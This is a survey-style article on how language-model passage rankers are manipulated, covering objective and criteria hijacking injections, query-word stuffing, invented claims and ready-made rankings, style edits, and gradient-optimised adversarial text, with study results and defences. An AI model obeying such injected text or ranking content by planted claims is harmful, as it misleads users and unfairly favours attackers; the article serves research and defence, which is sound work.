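# Prompt injection and other manipulation of passage ranking by language models

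## How language models rank passages and what a page's author can influence

Passage ranking means ordering short texts by how well they answer a query. Large language models now do part of this work in search engines and research tools. An operator puts the query and some candidate passages into a prompt, and the model's output determines which passage comes first. The passages come from outside web pages or product descriptions, and their authors gain when the model ranks their text first. An author can therefore add words meant for the model. If the model treats those words as an instruction, the addition is a prompt injection.

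*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a study of such additions, uses the example query "what types of food can you cook sous vide". (Sous vide is cooking vacuum-sealed food in a water bath at a controlled temperature.) Running a language model over every stored page would take far too much computation, so a fast search step, the first-stage retriever, picks the candidates. In most experiments this is BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the query words it contains. In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) used BM25 to narrow 8.8 million passages to 100 per query. The language model, here called the ranker or reranker, then reorders those 100.

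A person may read the top few passages, or a second model may read them and write an answer from them. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), the reader is an agent that issues its own search queries step by step and sees only the results that the reranker selects. Commercial systems work similarly. On the blog of the search-software company Vespa, Bratseth quotes the answer engine Perplexity's description of its own ranking, in which fast scorers narrow the candidates and stronger rerankers make the final selection.

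### Four ways to get a ranking out of a model

Two passages from the sous vide example show how the schemes differ. Passage A lists foods that suit the method: meat, fish, almost any vegetable, eggs, many fruits. Passage B is about the invention of a kitchen tool called the Searzall. It explains sous vide in passing and does not answer the question.

In pointwise ranking, each prompt contains the query and one passage, with a yes-or-no question such as whether the passage answers the query. The answers alone would only sort passages into two groups, so the system also uses the probability the model gave to its answer. Qin and colleagues define the score as 1 + p(Yes) when the output is yes and 1 − p(No) when it is no. If the model said yes to passage A with probability 0.9 and no to passage B with probability 0.8, A would score 1.9 and B 0.2. In another version, the model's task is to generate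 a query from the passage, and the score is the probability of the user's actual query. Both versions need token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. They also need calibrated scores, so that 0.9 means the same thing for A as for B even though the model judges them in separate prompts.

Pairwise ranking puts two passages, A and B, in one prompt, and the model outputs the label of the more relevant one. Qin and colleagues run each pair twice, with the order swapped. A passage wins if both runs favour it, and conflicting answers count as a tie.

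*A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking* (Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) extended this to small sets of passages. A setwise prompt might contain A, B and two more passages on cooking times and equipment. The model still outputs a single label, that of the most relevant passage.

In listwise ranking, the prompt holds a numbered list of passages and the model writes out the whole order, in a form like [1] > [4] > [3] > [2]. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced RankGPT, a widely used prompt for this. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), a study of injected text in complete retrieval systems, still uses it. The model can omit or repeat items, and newer models still have this problem. In *SPD* (Laftchiev, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B typically named between 21 and 27 items when ordering lists of 50, and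 it completed only about 1% of the lists. The researchers appended the missing items in their original order.

### From comparisons to a full order

Each pairwise or setwise output compares only a few passages, so a sorting procedure has to combine many outputs into a ranking. The most thorough procedure compares every pair, gives each passage one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and ranks the passages by their totals. Comparing every pair of 100 passages in both orders takes 100 × 99 = 9,900 model calls for one query.

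Since readers mostly look at the top ten passages, a system can stop once it has found them. Heap sort arranges the passages in a tree where every parent ranks above its children, so the best passage ends up at the root. The system removes that passage, repairs the tree with a few more comparisons, and repeats until it has ten. Bubble sort starts at the bottom of the list and moves the better passage in each comparison upward, so ten passes yield the top ten. Setwise prompts speed up both methods because a parent and its children fit into one prompt.

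Listwise ranking needs a different method because 100 passages may not fit in a prompt. RankGPT orders a window of 20 passages, starting with ranks 81 to 100, then moves the window up ten places and repeats. The best ten passages from each window are ranked again with the next ten candidates, so a passage from the bottom can reach the top after nine prompts.

Zhuang and colleagues counted the calls to Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, on a standard test set, the 2019 Deep Learning track of the TREC evaluation campaign. Their listwise version used windows of four passages and ran for five rounds, because that model accepts only short prompts.

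| Scheme | Passages in the prompt | Model output | Calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | Yes or no, with its probability | 100 |
| Pairwise, all pairs | 2 | Label of the better one | 9,900 |
| Pairwise, heap sort | 2 | Label of the better one | about 242 |
| Setwise, heap sort | 3 | Label of the best one | about 130 |
| Listwise, sliding window | 4 | Full order of the four | 245 |

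A later reproduction, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025), found nearly the same counts for the setwise method. Ranking time depends on both the number of calls and how many tokens the model writes in each. Laftchiev and colleagues at Meta measured 1,807 milliseconds per request for a small listwise ranker that reasons before it answers, and 88 milliseconds without the reasoning. They reduced the time to 28 milliseconds by training a model of the same size to produce the whole order in one pass.

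The sorting procedure also matters to someone trying to push a passage up, because it affects how many comparisons the passage must win to reach first place. Under bubble sort, a passage at rank 80 must beat all 79 above it to reach first place in a single pass. In a heap of 100 passages, it has at most six levels to climb.

### Position bias

A model's choice between passages depends partly on where they appear in the prompt, and this position bias makes sorting less reliable. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, moved the relevant passage through all 20 positions of a listwise prompt and found that existing rerankers did worse when it appeared late. They suspect this is because the architecture gives early tokens a disproportionate share of the model's attention and because relevant passages mostly appear near the front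 in the training data. Their model, trained on rebalanced data, performed almost evenly across the 20 positions, but it did worse than one competitor when the relevant passage was in the first three.

In *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025) rate sensitivity to input order as low for pointwise, medium for pairwise and high for listwise ranking. Setwise ranking held up well when Zhuang and colleagues reversed or shuffled the BM25 order. Order sensitivity complicates tests of an attack, since a passage may rank highly because of its position in the prompt and not the words added to it. Swapping pairs and shuffling lists helps separate the two effects.

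### How researchers measure an attack

Attack success rate is the share of valid trials in which the injected passage (the one with the added text) is chosen or put first. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) first run the ranker on clean passages, then add the text to a passage it did not choose and run the ranker again. In the sous vide example, they would add the text to B, and the attack would succeed if the model then named B.

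The rate is calculated only from trials with usable ("valid") output, which can raise it considerably when a model often breaks the required format. In one of Yin and colleagues' listwise tests, Qwen3-32B put the injected passage first in 1,665 of 3,031 valid outputs, or 55%. Over all 4,096 trials, the rate would be 41%.

The other common measure, nDCG@10, scores the first ten results as a whole. It runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant passages move towards the top. Human assessors grade the passages for relevance, from 0 to 3 on the TREC sets. Each passage in the top ten contributes its grade divided by log₂(rank + 1), so the same passage adds less to the score further down. (Some versions replace the grade with 2^grade − 1.) nDCG@10 is the sum of these contributions divided by the highest sum any ordering could reach.

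Suppose passage A is the only relevant one among the 100. If A is at rank 1, nDCG@10 is 1/log₂(2), or 1.0. At rank 2 the score is 1/log₂(3), or 0.63, at rank 4 it is 0.43, and below rank 10 it is 0. An injection that lifts passage B from a low rank to first place and pushes A to second therefore lowers nDCG@10 by 0.37. If three equally relevant passages held the first three places, the same injection would push them to ranks 2, 3 and 4 and lower the score to 0.73. If the injected passage is as relevant as the one it displaces, nDCG@10 does not change, even if the result is unfair to the other author. Attack success rate and nDCG@10 measure different things, so a high attack success rate does not show how much worse the search results became.

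BM25 alone scored 0.51 on the 2019 TREC set in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments. Flan-T5-XL raised this to 0.65 with pointwise ranking, 0.69 with setwise heap sort and 0.71 with all pairs. Many papers report the score multiplied by 100.

### The attacker's position

The attacker in this literature is a content provider who controls one document. The provider writes the document's text and chooses where to place an addition, but does not control the query, the operator's prompt, the model or the competing passages. The prompt alone is hard to guess. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) combined a handful of wording and ordering choices into 48 pairwise, 144 setwise, 288 listwise and 768 pointwise prompts in *An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers*. The operator also decides how much of a passage the model sees. Sun and colleagues cut passages to 80 words, Yin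 and colleagues to 8,000 tokens, and an addition after the cut has no effect.

A page's author can influence the ranking through the passage's place in the prompt. A language model receives the operator's instructions and the passages as one stretch of text, with nothing that reliably separates the instructions it should follow from the passages it should judge. The RankGPT prompt even puts the passages in user messages, just like the ranking request. Qian and colleagues blame models' failure to tell where a document ends and an instruction begins, and their failure to stick to the original criteria when instructions conflict. Injected instructions can replace the ranking task (objective hijacking) or keep the task but change what counts as relevant (criteria hijacking).

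A ranking attacker wants only a higher place in the list, but prompt injection can have broader aims. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), the adversary wants a retrieval system to carry out arbitrary instructions. Both kinds of attack depend on the first-stage retriever retrieving the text, and an edited page may fail at that step.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box attacks as those with full access to the model, including its architecture and training data. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, while a black-box attacker knows nothing of the model's internals and can at most send queries and see the output. *PRADA* (2022) splits the black-box case further, by whether the attacker can see relevance scores or only the final order. Seeing only the order is the harder and more realistic condition.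 Qian and colleagues class objective hijacking as grey-box and criteria hijacking as black-box. In objective hijacking, the injection dictates the answer and has to match the output format the operator expects, so its author must know or guess the ranking scheme.

### Attacks on earlier rankers

Early web spammers repeated likely query words in a page, which worked against rankers that matched terms until spam filters began to catch it. Neural rankers compare meanings, so manipulating them required subtler edits. Bigdeli and colleagues sort these into word substitutions, short inserted trigger sequences, and sentences that a language model writes to link the page to the query. According to *RobustMask* (2025), early work mostly assumed white-box access, including the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the score. Later attackers instead queried the target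 many times and trained a surrogate model to imitate it. In *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023), this black-box attack performed about as well as the white-box version. But such attacks weaken markedly when the surrogate's training data come from a different domain, according to Bigdeli and colleagues. Their own method needs no surrogate, and it moved almost 96% of target documents from ranks 51 to 100 into the top ten, but it still has to compute a new text for each document and query. The injections of Qian and colleagues are fixed templates that need no gradients, trial queries or surrogate, because they exploit the ranker's ability to follow written instructions.

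## Two forms of injected instruction, one replacing the task and one redefining relevance

Both injections that Qian and colleagues tested begin with a marker, a string that appears in no other passage. An attacker cannot know whether the operator's prompt will label the injected passage A, B or [4], so the injected instructions identify it by the marker. In objective hijacking, the instructions replace the task of judging relevance with that of finding the marker. In criteria hijacking, the model must still name the most relevant passage, but the instructions redefine relevance as containing the marker.

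### Objective hijacking in the sous vide prompt

Qian and colleagues take the pairwise prompt of Qin and colleagues and add the injection to passage B, the one about the Searzall. The model then reads, in this order:

1. The operator's question, which of two passages is more relevant to the query about sous vide foods.
2. Passage A, the list of suitable foods, in quotation marks.
3. An opening quotation mark and the original text of passage B.
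4. The marker and a closing quotation mark.
5. Text addressed to the assistant, which cancels the earlier instructions, rules out an answer based on relevance and asks for the letter of whichever passage contains the marker.
6. The operator's last line, which asks for "Passage A" or "Passage B".

The operator's question and the injected text conflict. A model that follows the operator compares the passages and answers A, because only A lists foods, while one that follows the injected text looks for the marker and answers B. The last line does not help settle the conflict, since it gives the permitted answers without mentioning relevance again.

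Finding a string is much easier than judging relevance. The resulting answer, such as the letter B, looks like any other, so a sorting procedure cannot detect that the model produced it by looking for a marker.

### Criteria hijacking in the same prompt

Qian and colleagues work through the sous vide prompt only for objective hijacking, but their criteria template fits the same passage. Only the text addressed to the assistant changes, and it now contains instructions to treat the marked passage as the most relevant regardless of its content and to give the marker more weight than any other factor when judging relevance.

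Under either order, the model still has to answer the operator's question of which passage is more relevant to the sous vide query. The conflict is over what "relevant" means. A is more relevant in the ordinary sense because it answers the query, while B is more relevant in the injected sense because it has the marker. If the attack works, the model again outputs B.

### What each form requires the attacker to know

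An attacker using objective hijacking has to know the operator's output format, because the injection replaces the output instruction along with the task. If the operator asked for a full list and the model obeyed an injected order to output a single letter, the software could not read the result as a ranking.

Criteria hijacking leaves the output format to the operator. The model picks the most relevant passage by the attacker's standard, then reports it as a label or a list, depending on what the operator's prompt requests. The attacker only has to assume that the prompt asks about relevance.

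The replication by Yin and colleagues shows how much the format can matter. The original listwise prompt for objective hijacking contained an error that led to invalid outputs, which they corrected after consulting Qian and colleagues. Even with the corrected prompt, Llama-3.3-70B gave valid output in only 2,919 of 4,096 listwise trials on the 2019 TREC set, compared with 4,043 under criteria hijacking. For GPT-4.1-mini the counts were 3,502 and 4,095. Qwen3-8B almost always gave valid output under both attacks (4,096 and 4,073), so the problem also depends on the model.

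The attacker needs to know the output format because the injection tells the model what to output, not because it replaces the task. An injection that replaced the task but left the format to the operator would not require this knowledge. The link between objective hijacking and format knowledge comes from the template that Qian and colleagues wrote.

### When the attacker has succeeded

Qian and colleagues write the attacker's goal as an inequality. With Q for the query, d̂* for the injected passage and dⱼ for a rival, it is

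f(Q, d̂*, dⱼ) > f(Q, dⱼ, d̂*) for every rival dⱼ.

They call f the ranking function but do not define the number it returns. The two sides differ only in the order of the passages, so f presumably measures how strongly the ranker prefers the passage listed first. If so, the inequality is too weak. Suppose the ranker picks the first passage with probability 0.9 when the injected passage comes first, and with probability 0.6 when the rival comes first. The inequality holds, since 0.9 is greater than 0.6, but the ranker still usually picks the rival when the rival comes first. This can easily happen with a ranker that favours the first position.

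The attacker wants the ranker to choose the injected passage over each rival, whether it comes before or after that rival in the prompt. In a setwise or listwise prompt, the injected passage has to beat all the others however the operator shuffles them.

The pairwise tests present each pair of passages in both orders, but the attack success rate counts each order as a separate trial. A high rate can therefore include pairs that the injected passage won in only one order. A ranking system that runs each pair twice would count those pairs as ties.

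### Boundary confusion and priority confusion

Qian and colleagues attribute both attacks to two weaknesses. The first is boundary confusion, in which the model fails to separate the document from the instruction. It would read the text after the marker in the sous vide prompt as part of the operator's request, although whoever wrote passage B put it there. The second is priority confusion, in which the model drops the original criteria when instructions conflict. It would recognize two incompatible requests and follow the wrong one.

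General research on prompt injection makes a similar distinction. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, treats separating instructions from data as related to, but different from, deciding which instruction prevails. The difference matters for defences because marking more clearly where each passage begins and ends could reduce boundary confusion, while priority confusion calls for training models to rank instructions by source.

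The sous vide prompt is an awkward example of boundary confusion, though, because a person reading the raw prompt might also think the operator had written the injected instructions. Only quotation marks show where passage B ends, and the injected text includes a closing quotation mark before its instructions, so the punctuation places them outside the passage.

### Whether the experiments can tell the two apart

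The trials cannot distinguish between the two weaknesses, because each records only which passage the model chose, and both weaknesses would lead to the same choice. Either weakness alone could explain the attacks' success in pairwise, setwise and listwise ranking, which Qian and colleagues take as a sign of fundamental weaknesses.

Comparing the two attacks does not settle the matter either. In pairwise tests, objective hijacking succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B in nearly every trial, while criteria hijacking succeeded in only 3% to 4%. Both injections use the same marker, closing quotation mark and kind of address to the assistant. If the model treated one as the operator's words, it presumably treated the other that way too, so boundary confusion alone does not explain the gap. Priority confusion might, since only objective hijacking explicitly cancels the earlier instructions. Alternatively,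 a small model may be able to find a marker but not to apply an unfamiliar definition of relevance.

Some tests outside ranking isolate one weakness, such as boundary confusion. The SEP test, which *ASIDE* (2025) uses, places an unrelated instruction in either the data part or the instruction part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction in the instruction part but not in the data part. Following it from the data part suggests boundary confusion because the instruction has nothing to do with the original task.

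*Control Illusion* (2025) instead tests which constraint models follow when constraints of known rank conflict. Depending on the model, answers explicitly acknowledged the conflict in 0% to 20.3% of cases. When GPT-4o models did acknowledge it, they almost never followed the lower-ranked constraint. Some apparent failures to prioritize may therefore be failures to notice the conflict.

Longer answers also reveal more about a model's errors than a ranker's single letter does. *IHEval* (2025) found that most errors came from models taking the lower-priority instruction for their main task, with some exceptions. When Claude 3 Sonnet was given one instruction to extract verbs and another to translate into Spanish, for example, it listed the verbs in Spanish, apparently treating the two instructions as compatible. A pairwise ranker has to answer A or B, so its output would not reveal this kind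 of confusion.

Reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, also provide evidence. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) used them to sort wrong answers by whether the model had missed or misstated a relevant instruction, resolved a conflict wrongly, or reached the right decision and then violated it in the answer. One model noted that it must not reveal an access code, then revealed it while rewriting its instructions as pseudocode, a failure that neither boundary confusion nor priority confusion describes.

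This method would still need adapting to test Qian and colleagues' explanation. Kariyappa and Suh count mistakes about an instruction's source and mistakes about precedence as the same kind of failure, so their method would often group boundary confusion with priority confusion. They also treat the traces as evidence, not as a complete record of what the model computed.

The most direct evidence for boundary confusion comes from probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes on texts that were identical except for the role label around them, such as "user" or "tool output", so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. On injected text, the probes mostly detected the role that the text imitated, even though its label gave a different one. Across 1,000 attempts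 to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Those experiments were on chat models and agents, whose prompts label the source of each text. The pairwise ranking prompt has no such labels, so the model has even less information about where each text comes from. Boundary confusion therefore probably also partly explains why rankers are vulnerable. How much priority confusion adds is an open question.

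### Where the two forms blur

Criteria hijacking should still have the model judge relevance, but one of its two instructions defines the marked passage as the most relevant "regardless of its actual content", which leaves the model nothing to judge. In a pairwise prompt, a model that follows this instruction gives the same answers as one that only looks for the marker.

The order to weigh the marker above other factors still leaves the model something to judge. If two passages both had the marker, the model would have to choose between them by ordinary relevance. In a list of four with one marked passage, it would still have to rank the other three. The template contains both orders, so the results do not show which one caused the effect. The definition of objective hijacking is also not settled. Yin and colleagues describe it as telling the model to output the injected passage as the most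 relevant, which is close to what the "regardless" order does.

*Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) draws a stricter line between changing a model's goal and changing its reasoning. An attack counts as changing the reasoning only if the operator's instruction stays unchanged, the answer changes, and no injected text directly commands an answer or overrides the task. In the paper's spam-filter example, the injected text gives a false rule about which emails count as spam, and the model still has to examine the email to apply the rule. By this definition, the "regardless" order is objective hijacking, because it dictates the verdict.

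Liu and colleagues also checked whether the original task survived an attack. They added side instructions to the operator's prompt, such as a request to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Gemma-3-27B followed the JSON instruction 98% of the time under their criteria attack, and between 24% and 49% of the time under attacks that replaced the goal. Qian and colleagues' criteria hijacking would probably pass this test, since it does not interfere with the output format. Liu and colleagues' two standards would then disagree about whether it preserves the task.

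It is better to sort these cases by whether the content of the passages can still change the outcome. It can under a false rule, because the model has to check the text against that rule. The "regardless" order fixes the outcome whatever the passages contain, so it is better understood as replacing the task, even though it borrows the word "relevant" from the original one.

A sentence like "this passage best answers the query" is hard to classify for another reason. It is grammatically a claim, which the model could check against the rest of the passage. But the operator has just asked which passage best answers the query, so the sentence also gives the model an answer to copy. Kariyappa and Suh argue that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on its context. In their example, an email asks when a product will be released. The email is data if the user wants a summary of the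 inbox, but it implies an instruction to give the date if the user wants the model to reply. Likewise, "this passage best answers the query" is ordinary self-promotion when a model is summarising the page, but works much like an order when the model is ranking it.

Conversely, a sentence can have the form of an order when nobody is giving one. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) separates commands that a text issues from commands that it only quotes. An article on web security might quote an injected instruction in full and still be the best result for a query about prompt injection. A ranker that penalised every passage containing an order would rank this article too low.

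Reynolds also warns that a response alone may not reveal the process behind it. If a ranker picks B after reading that B best answers the query, it may have accepted the claim as evidence or followed it as an instruction. These two processes may not differ much inside the model. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied two tasks with four options each. In one, a persuasive text supported a wrong answer to a factual question. In the other, the model had to choose the best web document, and one document ended with an instruction to favour it.

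In both tasks, the outcome depended mainly on a few attention heads, components that control which earlier parts of the text the model draws on. These heads copied whichever option they attended to, and the added text redirected them to the attacker's option. The pattern appeared in four families of open models. Claims and directives may still differ in strength even if they act through the same mechanism. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) found in matched trials that claims promoted the target more than directives did.

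## Text that wins a high rank without giving orders

Objective hijacking and criteria hijacking both give the model orders. Other text can raise a passage's rank without an order, because the ranker treats it as a sign that the passage is relevant or good. An author can insert words from the query, make unsupported claims or change the style. Some attackers instead run a program that searches for any wording that raises the passage's rank. The program may find claims, directives or gibberish, so this method overlaps with the others.

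### Query words in irrelevant passages

The easiest thing to add to passage B, about the Searzall, is the query itself. Tamber and Lin (2025) tested this old spam technique on newer models in *Illusions of Relevance*. They inserted either the whole query or only its main words into random web passages and into "scrambled" passages, strings of unrelated words.

Adding the query to a passage often worked on small rerankers trained to score one passage at a time. When the query appeared once at the start of a random passage, MonoT5-base, a 220-million-parameter reranker, ranked that passage first among 100 candidates in 7.6% of trials. Repeating the query three times raised this to 29.3%. With three repetitions, a larger version of the model ranked scrambled passages first in 39% of trials. Those passages had no meaning, so the model must have been responding to the query words.

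Large language models did much better. GPT-4o graded passages from 0 to 3, and it gave a 2 or 3 to at most 1% of the irrelevant passages, however often the query words appeared. It did worse when Tamber and Lin added an unrelated sentence to a passage that did answer the query. With the sentence at the start, 98% of these passages got a 2 or 3, and 53% got a perfect 3. A second unrelated sentence raised the share of perfect scores slightly, to 56%. A perfect score is harder to defend than a 2, which may be fair because the passage still contains the answer.

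An attacker can get unrelated content, such as an advertisement, ranked highly by adding it as a sentence to a passage that already ranks well. The attack does not make a poor passage rank higher. The attacker can also have a language model write the good passage instead of finding one. Tamber and Lin added a sentence to each of the 200-word answers that GPT-4o had written to the queries, and GPT-4o as the judge gave all of them a perfect score.

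Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* that query words can mislead large models too. They compared the relevance grades of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B with those of human assessors on the 2022 TREC set. Without added text, GPT-OSS overestimated relevance at a rate of 22% and Qwen3 at 26%. Inserting the query in one of eight languages raised the rate to 25–31% for GPT-OSS and 30–38% for Qwen3.

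Instructions had a larger but less consistent effect than query words, which worked at least a little in every language. An English instruction raised the rate for GPT-OSS to 69%, while the Swahili version lowered it to 18%, below the rate for unedited passages.

The difference from GPT-4o's near-perfect record may come from the passages. Tamber and Lin inserted the query into random text, while TREC assessors mostly grade passages that some search system has retrieved, so many are at least on topic. Adding query words could get a borderline passage like B judged relevant without having the same effect on a random one. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models.

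### Unsupported claims

*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* compared claims with directives on two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The four queries asked for the best restaurants, wildlife tours, hotels and vegan pizza places in named cities. For each query and model, the researchers ran a web search, saved the pages and chose a business to promote. The model's original answer left that business unranked in seven of the eight cases and ranked it third in the other.

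The researchers then repeatedly gave the model the same pages in the same order, changing only one page. An attacker model edited that page, the target model wrote its ranked answer, and a judge model reported the business's position. The attacker could use this feedback to try again, up to 20 times. In each trial, it could use only one of 23 techniques, which differed in where the text went and whether it was a claim or a directive.

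The business ranked first in 62 of 124 trials. To check that this was not random variation, the researchers ran each of the eight cases 20 times with unedited pages, and the business never ranked first in those 160 runs.

The 50% success rate combines two groups of trials. In the 92 trials that covered all 23 techniques on two of the queries, the business reached first place 40 times (43%). In the other 32 trials, which used only eight techniques that had already done well and the two remaining queries, it reached first place 22 times (69%).

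Most of the 62 successes took several attempts, and only 12 came on the first try. But successful edits usually kept working. Across ten fresh sessions for each one, the business came first 94% of the time with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet. Edits developed against Sonnet also worked well on Haiku where the researchers could test this, but edits developed against Haiku put the business first on Sonnet only about a fifth of the time.

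Claims produced larger rank gains than directives wherever the researchers could compare the two in the same position on the page. They measured normalised rank gain, which is the starting rank minus the best rank reached, divided by one less than the length of the list. Its maximum is 1.

| Position of the added text | Claims | Directives |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 0.958 | 0.208 |
| Link and image attributes | 0.562 | 0.146 |
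| Link and image attributes, encoded | 0.500 | 0.375 |

A business missing from a top-five list counts as sixth, so it scores a gain of 1 by moving up to second place, since (6 − 2)/4 = 1. The same difference appears when only first places are counted. In visible text, claims reached first place in 10 of 12 trials and directives in 2 of 12.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to directives, because one of the three visible techniques was an instruction not to recommend a rival, which does not directly promote the target. Excluding that technique raises the mean gain for directives from 0.21 to 0.28, still far below the gain for claims. Much of the difference comes from Sonnet, for which visible directives produced a mean gain of only 0.04, compared with 0.92 for claims. For Haiku, the gains were 0.38 and 1.00.

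The visible claims were invented questions and answers, supposed expert opinions, and ready-made rankings with the target at the top. Ready-made rankings reached first place in all four cases that covered all 23 techniques. A ready-made ranking is a little like the injected sentence "this passage best answers the query", since a model that has to write a ranking can copy one from a page.

In one trial with Sonnet, the attacker was promoting a wildlife tour operator and could change only link and image attributes on its website. General praise earned the operator an honourable mention. An invented review score and ranking, similar to the evidence Sonnet had cited for rivals, moved it to second place. The answer still attributed the claim to the operator, which "markets itself as" top-rated. Two attempts later, the operator reached first place and the answer presented the invented figures as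 fact.

These results come from four queries and one provider, Anthropic. Trials on the same query and model share a page, a target and a set of competitors, so the 124 trials provide much less evidence than 124 independent tests would. Success rates ranged from 26% to 100% across cases. The experiment assumed that a search had already retrieved the edited page, and the other pages never changed, so the results don't show how often such an edit would work in live search.

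The attacker was also allowed to invent claims. The experiment shows that invented claims can work better than directives, but it did not test whether true claims would work as well.

### What a filter for instructions would miss

A defence that looks only for instructions would miss most of the text in this section. Sonnet sometimes identified the directives as embedded instructions and named the page they came from. It did not reliably flag claims, which look like ordinary marketing. A filter that removed every directive would also have left in place the ready-made rankings, which were the most effective visible technique.

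Vo and colleagues saw a similar problem with PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model removes injected text before the judge reads the passage. It worked well on instructions, and for GPT-OSS it lowered the rate of overestimation under English instructions from 69% to 25%. But it usually left query words in the passage because the filtering model did not identify them as an injection. The researchers had to change the filter to look for the query explicitly.

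Claims are harder to filter than query words because their wording does not show whether they are false. "The highest-rated hotel in town" is useful information if true, but a pairwise ranker receives only two passages, so it cannot check the claim. *SIREN* suggests, but does not test, giving less weight to a claimed ranking that appears on only one page and has no support from independent sources. This would also penalise a new business whose true claims nobody else has repeated yet.

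### Changes of style

An author can also keep the content and change how it reads. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models that grade chatbot answers. Its program, BITE, chose among eight kinds of edit, such as changing the length or tone, and a second model made the edit. BITE used a bandit algorithm to balance repeating edits that had raised the scores of similar answers against trying edits whose effects were less certain.

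After 25 rounds, BITE raised scores by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale, depending on the judge. Simple prompt injections raised them by at most 1.3. This comparison favours BITE because it had 25 attempts, while each injection had one. Choosing the best of 25 scores also produces some improvement by luck, since a judge does not always give the same answer the same score.

Yang and colleagues ran two controls with the same number of attempts as BITE. One repeatedly rewrote the text for clarity, and the other chose style edits at random. On a set of research papers graded by DeepSeek-R1, the average score rose from 5.7 to 6.8 with rewriting for clarity, 7.3 with random edits and 7.6 with BITE. More than half of BITE's gain could therefore be had by rewriting for clarity, which an honest author might do anyway.

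All five judges preferred longer answers and more italics, but they disagreed on other features. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gave higher scores to text with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave it lower scores. Edits that worked on one judge often failed on another, so an attacker would have to test edits on the target model or a closely related one.

It is unclear how much of this applies to search, because the judges graded complete chatbot answers, singly or in pairs, not web passages. A ranker that cuts passages to a fixed length would also limit the benefit of making them longer.

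### Text found by automated search

An attacker who does not know what a model prefers can let a program find out. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, did this with a list of ten fictitious coffee machines. They wanted Llama-2's answer to begin with the number 1 and the name of their chosen machine. If z is that opening, the program looks for added text that minimises

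loss = −log p(z | the prompt with the added text).

Here p is the probability that the model writes z. If p rises from 1% to 50%, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7. The loss is a more useful target than the rank itself because it reflects small improvements. A change that raises p from 1% to 2% will probably not alter the ranking, but it lowers the loss, so the program can detect the improvement.

**Gradient methods** use the model's internals to decide what to change. Kumar and Lakkaraju began with a row of placeholder tokens. At each step, their program used the gradient to find replacement tokens that were likely to reduce the loss, and swapped one in. The resulting text was gibberish to a human reader, but after 100 steps, Llama-2 made the $199 ColdBrew Master its top recommendation for a user who had asked for an affordable machine. Without that text, it almost never recommended the product.

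The text was partly fitted to one order of the products. When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the list, the text improved the ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of 200 runs and made no difference in most of the others. For a cheaper machine that normally came second, it helped about as often as it hurt. When they also shuffled the products during the search for the text, it became more reliable for both machines.

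Later gradient methods also try to produce readable text. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) minimises a weighted sum of the ranking loss, a measure of how unnatural the text is, and a penalty for openly promotional words. It adjusts all the words together and adds random noise so that the search does not settle too early. In one test on coffee machines, the average rank was 1.2 with the penalty and 1.6 when the program optimised rank alone, so openly promotional words were evidently not needed to win a high rank.

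In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) build the text one token at a time. Their method, RAF, uses gradients to shortlist candidates for the next token, then calculates the ranking loss and readability of each. Readability counts for more where the model is confident about the next token. Where many tokens would fit, RAF has more freedom to choose one that helps the ranking.

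The two papers report different results for StealthRank. With Llama-3.1-8B and ten products, Tang and colleagues reported an average rank of 1.5. Xing and colleagues tested it on the same model and found average ranks between 5.2 and 7.3, depending on the type of product, compared with 3.3 to 4.4 for RAF. A product with no advantage would average 5.5, so StealthRank often gave no benefit in their tests.

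Xing and colleagues say that earlier tests always put the target last in the list, but Tang and colleagues say they placed it at random. Different settings or test procedures might explain the gap. The 5.5 is also just the average of the ranks from 1 to 10, and neither paper's main comparison shows how the products ranked without added text.

**Methods that use a second model** to write the added text need only the ranker's output. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) had one model write several versions of an addition and tested each on the ranking model. They then gave the writing model the best versions with their results and asked it to improve them. *SIREN* works similarly, but restricts what the writing model may add.

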